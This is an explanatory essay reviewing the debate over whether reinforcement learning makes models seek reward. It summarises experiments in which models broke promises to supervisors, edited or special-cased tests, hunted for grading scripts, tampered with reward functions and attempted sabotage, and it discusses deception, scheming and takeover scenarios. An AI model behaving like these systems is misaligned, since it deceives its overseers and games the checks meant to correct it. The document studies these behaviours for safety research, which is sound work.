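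The same study cites results from Anthropic on its Claude models. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That representation was therefore helping the model earn reward, unless the steering made it worse at everything.

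A simple way to create a conflict between a model's grader and its users is to tell the model in the prompt that they prefer different styles of code. But a capable model may recognize the test and choose whatever it thinks the tester wants. When Højmark and colleagues put the preferences in the user's message, GPT-5.5 shifted towards the grader's style by 19 and 40 percentage points in two comparisons. When they added a line encouraging models to think about the evaluation, it instead shifted away from the grader's style by 9 and 5 points.

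### Giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs

The main experiment therefore changed the models' beliefs before the test, using *synthetic document finetuning*. The researchers generated thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers that treat a made-up claim as true, and trained the models to predict their text, much as in pretraining. The models then believe the claim, and nothing in the prompt reveals that they are being tested.

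Giving a model a single new belief isn't enough to show that it seeks a grader's approval, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. Suppose a model learns that graders like list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and starts to write more of them. It may want the graders' approval, or it may have concluded that its users like comprehensions too. A similar inference occurred in early trials, when a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions.

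In the final design, the documents set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer ordinary loops, and another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the grader's advantage over users is

$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops})-R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions}).$$

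A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of 0. For averages over several tests, the researchers used *log-odds* instead:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two shares in the first formula. This corrects for the fact that a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A rise from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by 1.4, and a rise from 90% to 99% multiplies them by 11, though both are nine points.

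The experiment used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and, as a control, an invented EU regulation that a coding model has little reason to care about. Their preferences differed on whether to use comprehensions, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should catch errors or stop when one occurs. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference, with the amount of text matched almost exactly. The documents never described how AI models behaved, because a model might simply have imitated such a description. Covering six pairs of parties, three style choices, and both ways of assigning opposing preferences within a pair required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint.

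### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gaps between the grader and users, leadership and EU law all grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoint. The estimated probability that the gap grew was 1.000, to three decimal places, in each comparison. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so o3 hadn't just become more responsive to anyone's preferences.

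The growth was clear on short Python problems, but on a set of coding tasks that also posed an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained relative to users was only 17%. The researchers don't know why, but the models may have recalled the documents less often in some settings.

Coding style has no moral weight, so the researchers also tried honesty. In some documents the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in others the roles were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, although it couldn't complete its coding task without it. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which it broke the promise:

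| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at about the same 87% rate before it had seen any of the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards finishing the task did not make it dishonest, but the opposite belief did make it mostly honest. If its behavior had depended mainly on what its developers wanted, the documents in which the leadership demanded honesty should have had the larger effect.

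The gap was also small at early checkpoints and large at late ones in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. Both tests suggest that a late checkpoint's good behaviour in a safety evaluation could depend on its belief that the evaluation rewards such behaviour.

### Whether the gap measures reward-seeking

To check the method, the researchers trained models to have known aims. They instructed gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to side with the grader, users or leadership in tasks where these disagreed. They kept the attempts in which it did so, removed the instruction, rewrote the reasoning to fit, and trained a separate copy on the set for each party. On short Python problems, every copy showed the largest gaps in favour of the party it had learned to please. On the other three evaluations, the copy trained to please users still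 leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the method at least detected the direction of the change.

Redwood Research provided a more independent test, with two models it had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The training rewarded any solution the tests accepted, and both models had learned to interfere with the tests. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from a Chinese company, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood had already noticed that the gpt-oss model took up reward hacking more thoroughly than Kimi did. The documents never mentioned interfering with tests, so a habit of interfering can't easily explain why these models changed their choice between loops and comprehensions.

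o3's gap may also grow because the late checkpoint thinks about the documents more often, which it does even when the researchers compare reasoning of equal length. They therefore repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% against each opposing party. This result is weaker than it looks, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers passed the filter on the ten evaluations the researchers had added for o3.

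When the models did recall the documents, they almost always recalled the grader's preference and rarely anyone else's. We would expect this of a reward-seeker, but also of a model for which reinforcement learning on code had made graders easier to remember than company leaders or European regulations. Højmark and colleagues suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely connected with code, but they haven't done so yet. They consider the memory explanation less likely because the gap also grew in scenarios about topics such as shutdown and oversight, although the models still had to write code in these.

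The results come from one training run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Geodesic's simulations suggest that what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it starts with, so another run might have produced different results. The method may also stop working on models that can detect planted beliefs, though there is little sign of this so far. A search of about 80,000 answers for written doubts about the documents found only one, which suggested that the grader's preference might be a red herring. One reader asked whether such doubts are rare only because no developer trains against such measurements yet. Højmark and colleagues have published their documents, so other groups can repeat the experiment.

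The most important limit for Turner's claim is that the gap is the same whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that seeks approval to avoid modification would follow the grader in all of these tests. So would a model that wants developers to deploy it, a motive Redwood Research considers about as plausible as wanting reward. The models acted differently depending on what they believed about the grader, so the loose use of "reward" is a poor explanation. The study doesn't rule out the other three explanations on Turner's list, including a pattern learned from pretraining text that reinforcement learning then strengthened.

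Training a copy of the model on further documents might help show whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or only as protection. Researchers could use the documents to teach the copy that nobody uses the grader's scores for anything. If it wants approval only as protection, it should then lose interest in approval.

### Teaching a model to think about tests

If reinforcement learning makes models more attentive to graders, better grading may not be enough to fix the problem. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) found a case in which even perfect grading failed. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong case specially. When told to pass the tests even if that meant doing so, the model special-cased the wrong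 test 28% of the time.

The researchers then collected 146 solutions, all honest, and checked many by hand. They removed the instruction from the prompts and trained the model on these solutions. On new problems of the same kind, the model special-cased the tests significantly more often than before. Training on the same solutions with the instruction left in the prompts made it do so less often.

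The reasoning that came with the solutions seems to explain this result. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model considers writing special conditions to satisfy the incorrect tests, then decides to implement the correct logic first. Training on this example rewards an honest program, but it also makes the model more likely to consider special conditions next time, when it may decide to use them.

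Ordinary reinforcement learning is partly protected against this because credit for sentences that don't affect the score averages out over many attempts. In this experiment, every example came from a prompt that made the model think about tests more than it otherwise would, so training consistently pushed its reasoning toward tests. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models reward hack today. The effect also depended on the model. GPT-4.1, which already special-cased tests often, did so less after training on the same examples, though still more than when the instruction stayed in the prompts.

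Turner, who had suggested the idea behind the experiment, counted the result as a success for his view that reward strengthens the thoughts that lead to it. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* thought the result supported only a weaker and obvious claim, that training on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. The 2022 essay was about the computations inside a network. Training makes whatever change most easily produces the same words, and that change may not strengthen the computation that first produced them. The commenter is right that the two claims differ. Repeating the experiment but training the model only on the final programs would show how much of the effect comes from the written reasoning, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

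*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* later reversed the method. It generates answers with prompts that discourage misbehaviour, then trains models on those answers as though the prompts had permitted it. This kept models from learning several bad behaviours that flawed training signals would otherwise have reinforced, including special-casing incorrect tests and flattering users. The same reward can therefore produce quite different models, depending on the model's reasoning when it earned the reward.

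Knowledge about graders can also guide behaviour that has never earned any reward. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, trained a model on documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it knew only from the documents. Three of four teams that examined the model without knowing how it had been trained worked out its hidden objective. The study shows that a language model can learn a general rule of doing whatever its grader likes, but the researchers set out to create such a rule, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary training produces one.

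*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to guess when ordinary training would make thinking about reward dominant. The rarer such thinking is at the start, the more kinds of task training needs before it becomes dominant, and the relationship is nearly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales. To take invented numbers, if making such thoughts a hundred times rarer means that training needs ten times as many kinds of task, making them another hundred times rarer means about ten times as many again. The growth of o3's gap is consistent with this model but can't test it, because the late checkpoint had more training and nobody varied the number of kinds of task.

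### How far the learned behaviour spreads

Some experiments test what else a model does after training has rewarded it for exploiting a grader. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained Claude models on a series of tasks that they could game in increasingly serious ways, starting with flattery. The last task, used only for testing, let the model change its own reward function. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%.

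The study emphasized that this happened at all, even though training had never rewarded that particular step. Turner considers its rarity exactly what the 2022 essay predicted. Even a rate ten times as high would be only a quarter of one percent, so these models clearly did not take every chance to increase their reward. But they were much less capable than those of 2026, and the test covered only tampering, so a model that works hard to please its grader but leaves the reward function alone would also have passed.

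In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to reward hack in coding environments from the company's own training. The researchers first gave a pretrained model documents or prompts describing ways to cheat, then rewarded it for solutions that included cheating. The model also began to misbehave in ways that training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage.

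The model may have learned something about what kind of AI it is. Its sabotage of a project doesn't look like the behaviour of an agent that simply wants reward, because sabotage brings no reward when nobody is scoring it. The change also affected much more than the model's attitude to graders, so it doesn't look like a narrow habit of cheating on tests. Inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that it may cheat, partly prevented the damage. The cheating and the reward were the same with this prompt, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned.

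### Turner's prediction and the 2026 results

In December 2025 Turner predicted that nobody would train a system with reinforcement learning and have it "spontaneously" turn into a reward optimizer. He would accept that he was wrong if a peer-reviewed paper, a major laboratory's technical report or a credible replication described a system that met all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it takes more reward without completing the task over completing the task without more reward. It does so more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks.
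- This behaviour came from standard reinforcement learning. Nobody instructed the system to maximize reward or trained it on demonstrations of doing so.
- It tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

The ban on instructions is there because Turner thinks that anyone could get a language model to prioritize reward just by telling it to.

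The July 2026 study comes closest to meeting the condition about standard training. The o3 checkpoints came from a production run, and the tendency to side with the grader grew over that run. The documents came later and described preferences, not behaviour. Redwood's two models also learned to reward hack through ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks, although the tasks allowed cheating. The copies of gpt-oss-120b that learned to please one party don't count because they were trained on demonstrations.

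Turner's threshold concerns a choice between reward and the task. The 87% in the promise experiment appears to exceed it, but the experiment doesn't offer that choice, because a model that broke its promise finished its coding task and, as far as it knew, also got its reward. Keeping the promise could be considered part of the task, but the same behaviour would still need to appear in many other settings. In the style experiments, the model can write a good program in whichever style the grader prefers, so it never has to give up the task.

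The study's test with odd and even numbers is closer to what Turner had in mind. In the group of tests that includes it, the model aimed 39–42% of its final actions at the grader, well below 70%, and it may also have done the task in some of those cases.

The study also provides little evidence of attempts to influence the signal. When the o3 checkpoints had access to a command line, they searched for grading scripts or similar files in about a quarter to a third of the samples on the reward-seeking tests. Reading a grader's instructions can help a model score higher, but it doesn't change how the grader works. In the promise experiment, the model deceived its supervisor, who wasn't assigning the reward. Redwood's models did interfere with the tests that determined their reward, which arguably counts as influencing the signal. But after the document training, the gpt-oss version, with its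 gap of 86 points, edited the test file in only 2% of attempts on a task designed to tempt it. The gap doesn't show whether a model would tamper, because a model can follow a grader's preferences about quotation marks without being inclined to change the grader.

No system in these studies meets all three conditions, so Turner's prediction still holds. But it is narrower than the claim in the 2022 essay. A model that reliably gave up the task for reward, but never touched the reward process, would be a reward optimizer by Turner's own definition without contradicting the prediction. In December 2025 Turner acknowledged that there were no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. The July study supplies some, and they support his view less than the rarity of tampering does. Ordinary training made o3 give more weight to satisfying its grader, at the expense of what it took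 its users and developers to want. The experiments compared the grader with only three alternatives, so they don't show whether satisfying it became o3's main priority.

Turner's second prediction was that, even if a reward optimizer appears, nobody will show that reinforcement learning alone produced it, without help from stories about AIs that chase reward. One way to prove him wrong would be to repeat the result with a model that had not been trained on text about AI. The o3 experiment can't serve as this test, because the early checkpoint already had a concept of graders and a tendency to favor them. Repeating the experiment with a model that had no training text about AI would also be difficult. The documents attach a preference to a grader the model already has some idea of, and this model would have to learn what a grader is from the same documents that were meant to test its preference.

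## Who had assumed that agents maximize reward, and what the dispute brought to light

Turner wrote in *Reward is not the optimization target* that many people expected very capable trained policies to be reward optimizers, and that textbooks asserted this with little or no evidence. Byrnes had earlier complained that even experts sometimes talk sloppily, as if reinforcement learners made plans to maximize future reward. Turner thought many of them really believed it, as he had himself, even after his doctorate. He concluded that any reasoning built on this assumption was suspect until somebody found other support for it.

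### The textbook sentences

For an appendix, Turner looked through Google Scholar's top results for "reinforcement learning". One, a survey of the field, describes the agent's task as finding a policy that "maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement". Another, about animal learning, says that animals learn to choose actions that bring rewards, and it lists the expected sum of future rewards among their possible goals.

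Filan thought both sentences were correct on their plainest reading. He argued that maximizing reward is the agent's job in the sense that researchers would replace a training algorithm that did it badly. He described people designing a reward function that encourages good behaviour and leaving the maximizing to the agent. This is sensible because deciding what to reward is easier than working out how to do a difficult task.

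Filan took "reward" in the paper on animals to mean how good things like food and mating are for the animal. The paper allows that food may be worth less to an animal that has just eaten. An animal could well be motivated to maximize reward in this sense. Turner objected that nobody can add up instances of finding cheese, so the paper had to mean dopamine, an error signal in the brain, or the number that goes into the return. Filan replied that these are three different things, and that nobody can add up a chemical either. He thought the paper sometimes confused a number with the thing it measures, as non-mathematicians often do.

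Filan's reading makes the sentence about animals true. But if reward means whatever an animal values, we can't learn from the sentence whether the animal wants a signal in its brain, which was Turner's question. Someone could have written either sentence whether or not they understood Turner's distinction.

Turner also named Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, among those who held the mistaken view. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a passage from them that is better evidence than the ones Turner used. They explain there that an agent need not reach the maximum reward, but is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". The word "trying" suggests a motive, but Filan's defence could still work here if the textbook's "agent" includes the learning algorithm, which does push reward upwards.

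### "Reward is enough"

"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton and other DeepMind researchers, hypothesizes that maximizing reward is enough to produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence, including perception, language and social skill, without a separate objective for each. Turner spent fifteen minutes looking for a reinforcement learning researcher who had objected that reward is not the optimization target, found none, and concluded that the field didn't understand the point.

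Ngo answered that the hypothesis was consistent with Turner's own view, because reward could drive the growth of intelligence whether or not the resulting agent wants it. Similarly, a biologist can correctly say that evolution optimizes for genetic fitness even though people don't aim at it. Turner reread the paper, admitted that he had misunderstood part of it, and provisionally withdrew his comment, though he still thought that Sutton and his co-authors were missing the key points.

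Turner and Ngo also had different standards for understanding the point. Turner counted people as understanding it only if they stopped making statements that contradicted it, and he suspected that Ngo would count anyone who accepted it when asked. Researchers who meet Ngo's standard may not meet Turner's, so quotations alone were unlikely to settle how common the mistake was. Asking for predictions would be more informative. For example, researchers could be asked what a trash robot that has never touched its button will do once it learns what the button does. Anyone who answers that it will press the button simply because it was trained with reinforcement learning has made the inference Turner objected to, however they define an agent.

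### Yudkowsky's list of lethalities

In June 2022, the month before Turner's essay, Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Turner later wrote that Yudkowsky did not seem to deeply understand that reward is not the optimization target, and objected in particular to items 18 and 19.

In item 18 of the version published by MIRI, the research institute he founded, Yudkowsky argues that a reward signal from people is not a reliable guide to whether an AI did what they wanted. The AI can get a high signal by deceiving or replacing the people, so an AI that strongly optimizes the signal "will kill you". In item 19, he adds that current methods, as far as they work at all, can only aim a system at its sense data and its reward, and that a powerful enough AI with such a goal would kill everyone and keep control of its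 reward button.

These items seem to contain the mistake Turner described if they are read without item 16, where Yudkowsky says that training an AI very hard on an exact loss function (the measure that training tries to reduce) doesn't produce an AI that pursues that function. His evidence, like Turner's, is that evolution didn't make people pursue genetic fitness. Part of item 18 also describes what would happen even if the AI's goal did match the reward signal perfectly. Taken together, the items mean that training probably won't make reward the AI's goal, and that the AI would be lethal if it did.

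Turner has a better case against item 19, where Yudkowsky says that a trained system might come to care about something in the outside world, but only "by accident". Turner thinks reward ordinarily has this effect. A robot rewarded for putting trash away may come to care about the trash itself, which is an object in the world rather than a sensation or a number. He also points out that nobody knows how to make a trained network care about its sense data or its reward, so there is no reason to treat those as the goals current methods can reliably produce.

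Yudkowsky may mean by "accident" that developers can't choose which goals a system learns. He writes in item 17 that nobody has a general method for putting a particular goal into a system, or for checking that it is there. If so, he and Turner disagree less about reward than about how much control developers have over those goals.

They also draw on different evidence. Yudkowsky calls evolution the only known case of an outer optimization process producing a general intelligence. Turner answered that every human brain is another case. Like Byrnes, he considers learning within a lifetime a closer comparison to AI training than evolution is.

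Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a clearer example of the mistake than Yudkowsky's list. Bostrom expects reinforcement learning to end in wireheading, so he considers it an unpromising way to give an AI values. Turner, who thinks people acquire their values largely through reinforcement learning, objected that this dismisses the only method known to have produced human values.

### The exchange with Bengio

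Turner's most prominent example was Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a Turing Award winner. In Turner's account, Bengio told a workshop on AI alignment that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers, and cited Cohen's paper in support. Turner challenged him during questions, and Bengio was incredulous. They talked afterwards, and Turner sent him the 2022 essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too. Turner found this especially worrying because Bengio has a lot of influence on AI policy.

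A commenter suspected a misunderstanding, since Bengio might have meant that training searches for a policy that maximizes reward, not that the policy itself seeks reward. Turner was fairly sure Bengio had meant that the policy seeks reward, but added that Bengio later seemed to back away from the claim.

A transcript of a December 2023 talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment* (Bengio, 2023), probably records the public part of this exchange, although it doesn't name the questioner. The questioner asks how likely reinforcement learning is to produce an agent that maximizes reward. Bengio replies, "Right now, I would say not", and adds that he doesn't know about the systems of the next few years. The questioner then says that Cohen's results assume a policy that optimizes total reward, and that reinforcement learning doesn't produce one. Bengio asks, "You don't think that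 RL maximizes reward?" The questioner says no, and Bengio replies that he doesn't understand and suggests that they talk later.

If this is the same exchange, Turner was right that Bengio was incredulous but left out Bengio's first answer, in which he agreed with Turner about current systems. The commenter's explanation also becomes more plausible, because the opening question was about the agent that training produces, while Bengio's surprised reply was about "RL", which can easily mean the training process.

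Bengio's later work fits Turner's account better. He and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that a trained agent keeps trying to maximize the reward it expects, even if no reward comes once it is in use. They compare it to a bear cub trained with fish, which grows up, realizes how strong it is, and can then simply take the fish from its trainer. Similarly, they argue, an AI that never tampered with its reward during training might later realize that every past success had put a high number in a certain place in a computer's memory. It could then conclude that the best way to succeed was to write the number there itself, which they consider the correct way for it to generalize.

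The comparison assumes that the bear wanted fish from the start, which is a safe assumption about a hungry animal that eats its reward, but a typical policy never receives its reward. At the crucial step, Bengio and his co-authors specify a "reward-motivated agent", so their conclusion follows for an agent that already has this motive. The bear example gives little reason to expect that training will create the motive.

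More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, offered a different diagnosis in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace the danger to "learned implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that the designers never specified. In their view, a model may pick up human drives in pretraining, and training on human feedback then makes the problem worse by rewarding answers for their effect on raters. A model could learn to influence its raters this way without having reward as a goal, so this diagnosis doesn't need the claim that Turner disputed.

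### Whether researchers already knew

Several alignment researchers told Turner that his point was not new. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger, van Merwijk and three others, had distinguished the objective used in training from the objective of the resulting system, and explained how they can differ. *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay from the same year, came close to Turner's wording when it pointed out that reward optimizes a trained agent, but the agent isn't necessarily optimizing for reward. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, also from 2019, argued that reinforcement learning systems are not equivalent to reward-seeking agents, because rewards can guide training without being something the trained system values. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo wrote that an objective function is a powerful tool because samples from it shape an agent's motivations,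 not because it defines them.

Turner had cited *Utility ≠ Reward* in a footnote and explained how his view went further. He denied that reward encodes a goal at all, and he thought trained agents probably wouldn't strongly optimize any reward signal. He agreed with Ngo's passage but thought it was too mild to correct the mistakes he was seeing.

Hubinger liked the essay but said it was false that most alignment researchers had yet to understand its point. He accepted that many of them "used to be making this mistake", and Ngo said he had once made it himself. The three agreed that the mistake had been common, but disagreed about how many alignment researchers were still making it in 2022.

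Turner's evidence that researchers assumed agents maximize reward came from private conversations. One senior researcher made the mistake explicitly when predicting the result of a training scenario, then acknowledged it. Another made it after discussing the essay with him, and Turner said he was explaining the point every week. Another commenter also had to explain it often, but thought people understood it and just hadn't applied it to the rest of their reasoning. Nobody else can check these conversations, and they don't show how common the mistake was among researchers who never talked to Turner.

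Van Merwijk thought that *Risks from Learned Optimization* already contained the essay's basic idea. The paper describes a deceptive system that scores well in training so that training won't change its real goal. Van Merwijk argued that this only makes sense if training strengthens whatever computations led to the high score, even when those computations serve another goal. Turner skimmed the paper again and found mostly arguments about what training selects for. He granted that its authors had understood the point implicitly. Van Merwijk insisted that they had understood it explicitly, though he accepted that they might not have communicated it well.

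He also had a theory about why such disputes arise. One person explains an idea, and a second person doesn't understand it from the explanation. The second person works it out independently and writes a new explanation, believing it is the first to contain the insight. Then a third person does the same. Van Merwijk thought Turner was the second person in this sequence. People kept making the mistake after Turner had explained it to them, so some of them evidently hadn't understood his explanation either. Turner later reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was pleasantly surprised, and accepted that at least some people had understood the point before him.

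The idea they both claimed was that reward reinforces the computations that led to it. In his November 2022 correction, Turner described this as not true in general. The earlier works mainly established that a trained agent *need not* want reward. Turner made the bolder prediction that it generally *won't*, and the critics who disputed this, such as Christiano and Gray, didn't treat it as a familiar idea.

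### What people had taken for granted

These arguments exposed several unstated assumptions on one side or both. One was that "the agent" is a single thing. Ngo avoids confusion by asking separately what the learning algorithm optimizes and what the policy optimizes. He disliked Turner's title because it implies only one optimization target. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers if asked about the two separately, and Bengio's first answer in the transcript fits this prediction.

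Abel and colleagues describe a related gap in the theory. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment but not of an agent, which the theory mostly treats as a means of finding a solution. The environment model, called a Markov decision process, specifies the possible situations, what each action leads to and what reward follows. According to Abel and colleagues, the lack of a standard agent model makes it hard even to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents. Turner's 2023 note depends on that difference because it limits his claim to model-free methods.

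Many arguments also described the best possible policy and then assumed that training would produce it. Ngo brought this out when he asked Christiano why optimal policies were the most important case. He had already written in 2020 that the extreme optima of an objective function won't come up during training. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the belief that a trained model actually satisfies its training objective the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption*. They argue that it fails in all realistic conditions, and divide the shortfall into three parts:

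$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*)=\underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimization error}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{L(f_\Theta)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}$$

For the trash robot, let $L$ be the share of trash that a policy leaves on the floor in people's homes:

| Policy | Trash left in homes | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| $f^*$, the best conceivable policy | 1% | – |
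| $f_\Theta$, the best policy this network can represent | 3% | 2 points (approximation) |
| $\tilde f$, the policy that does best in the training rooms | 8% | 5 points (estimation) |
| $\hat f$, the policy that training actually delivers | 12% | 4 points (optimization) |

Maier and colleagues treat all three errors as at least zero, but the optimization error can be negative. If engineers stop training early, the robot may fit the training rooms less closely but do better in homes. The total error can't be negative, though, because $f^*$ is the best conceivable policy, and in practice the total will almost always be above zero.

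None of this shows whether a robot that leaves 12% of the trash behind cares about trash, button presses or neither. Maier and colleagues connect their assumption with Sutton and Barto's textbook, but in the passage that Abel and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto say explicitly that an agent doesn't have to reach the maximum. Sutton and Barto still hold that the agent tries to maximize reward, which is the idea Turner disputes.

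Turner himself had assumed a learner that starts out blank. His essay originally said that reward does not "magically" create thoughts about reward and then reinforce them. Ngo called this a straw man, arguing that an intelligent enough policy will know about reward from its general understanding of machine learning and its own situation. Turner agreed and changed "magically" to "automatically". He explained that he had meant to deny that reward would turn such thoughts into terminal values. He still expected the thoughts to come after other goals had formed, but he withdrew that argument in 2025 because of pretraining. Gray, by contrast, had imagined a network that already had a setting for how hard it tries to get reward. Neither had examined what a real network contains when it receives its first reward.

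Another habit was to treat reward as both the designer's goal and the agent's goal. Yudkowsky argued that alignment would be easier if a loss function captured exactly what people want. To illustrate how it fails to, he said that killing people and seizing a reward button would maximize reward. Turner objected that a loss function is a way of changing a network, not a statement of what anyone wants. Yudkowsky's example shows that the designers failed to express their goal, but it predicts what the AI will do only if the AI wants reward, and item 16 on his own list gives a reason to doubt that.

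Abel and colleagues also combine the two when they describe Sutton's hypothesis about reward and goals as saying that any goal a *designer* might have can be thought of as a *learning agent* maximizing reward. They criticize only the idea's account of what reward can express, not of what a trained agent will want. A reward function that depends on the current situation can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One axiom requires that any two experiences be comparable, so no such reward function can capture the preferences of a person who finds a walk on the beach and a breakfast impossible to compare.

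People on both sides wrote as if one argument could cover every kind of reinforcement learning. Bostrom had applied his claim about wireheading to any reinforcement agent, and Byrnes thought the early part of Turner's essay was just as sweeping in the opposite direction. Byrnes was reluctant to generalize about such agents because he sees reinforcement learning as a way of stating a problem that very different systems can solve. Hubinger defended calling reward an objective partly by arguing that anyone with AIXI could directly build a reward maximizer. Turner replied that AIXI and other planners with a built-in goal were the known exceptions to his argument. Christiano warned that it would be a "huge caveat" if the essay didn't apply to the policy-gradient and model-based methods that engineers actually use.

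A later commenter called the methods covered by Turner's 2023 note an irrelevant class, arguing that a language model learns in pretraining to imitate people, who plan with a model of the world. Turner's note covers a chatbot trained with PPO because of its algorithm, but the chatbot's network may have learned to plan like the agents that the note leaves out. The algorithm alone therefore doesn't settle which side's argument applies to the chatbot.

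## What the claim changes in arguments about AI risk

Turner wrote that any reasoning based on reward-maximizing agents was now suspect, but he didn't check which existing arguments for AI risk relied on it. Ngo asked whether the essay led to any specific disagreement with Ajeya Cotra, a researcher whose post had described how ordinary training could end in an AI takeover. Turner replied that he had considered going through the post, but had preferred to offer a new way of thinking rather than list other people's mistakes.

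### Which arguments need the premise

Giving the trash robot a different goal, such as having the trash in the can, shows which arguments depend on the robot wanting reward. Bostrom's claim that reinforcement learning tends towards wireheading is one of them, because a robot that wants trash in the can has no reason to hold the button down all day. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner concluded that wireheading was "never a high-probability problem" without a specific account of how thoughts about getting reward would come to dominate an agent's decisions.

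Part of Cohen's argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* still holds if the claim is true. The agent in the argument holds a sheet of paper in front of the camera only if it treats its rewards as evidence about what its goal is. But the later steps, where the agent stops people from interfering and keeps using resources to make its position safer, also apply to an agent with a different goal, as long as more resources would help it.

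Even if the claim is true, Pope's point still holds that the robot might take the button to protect its values, which Pope called power-seeking rather than reward-seeking. A robot that wants button presses will hold the button down, while Pope's robot might lock it in a drawer and go on tidying. In both cases, the person can no longer use the button to correct the robot.

Deceptive alignment, in which a system performs well in training in order to serve a goal of its own, as Carlsmith's schemers do, doesn't require the premise that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers either. *Deceptive Alignment*, a part of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, predicts that such a system will probably stop pursuing the training objective as soon as it no longer needs to perform well. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on Turner's essay, pointed out that the worry is about an agent having "some goal about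 the real world at all". To refute it, someone would have to argue that reinforcement learning doesn't select agents with any goals of their own. Turner answered that he hadn't been trying to refute it.

If anything, wanting reward can make long-term deception less likely. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, lists what deceptive alignment requires, including a goal about the external world and behaviour influenced by long-term goals. An agent that wants only a high reward for the current episode doesn't meet the second requirement. So if Turner is right that training rarely produces such agents, we can't conclude that deceptive alignment is rare. (Wheaton thinks it is unlikely for other reasons.)

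Some arguments about AI risk hardly depend on the agent's reasons. In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that an AI could behave like a sociopath because that seems to it the right way to be, or because it is explicitly thinking about its reward signal, with the "same result". The harm may be the same, but developers trying to prevent it would still want to know the reason, since only the AI that is thinking about reward would stop if they changed what they rewarded.

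### What to ask about a reward function

Alignment researchers often divide their problem in two. *Outer alignment* means finding an objective that would be good for people if an AI maximized it, and *inner alignment* means getting the trained AI to adopt that objective. Turner advised researchers to stop worrying about objectives that are safe to maximize, because he didn't expect training to produce an agent that maximizes them. He proposed asking instead what each reward schedule builds inside the agent. He still thought it useful to consider which policies would score highest, but mostly to list possible failures. He said researchers should then check whether training could produce each one.

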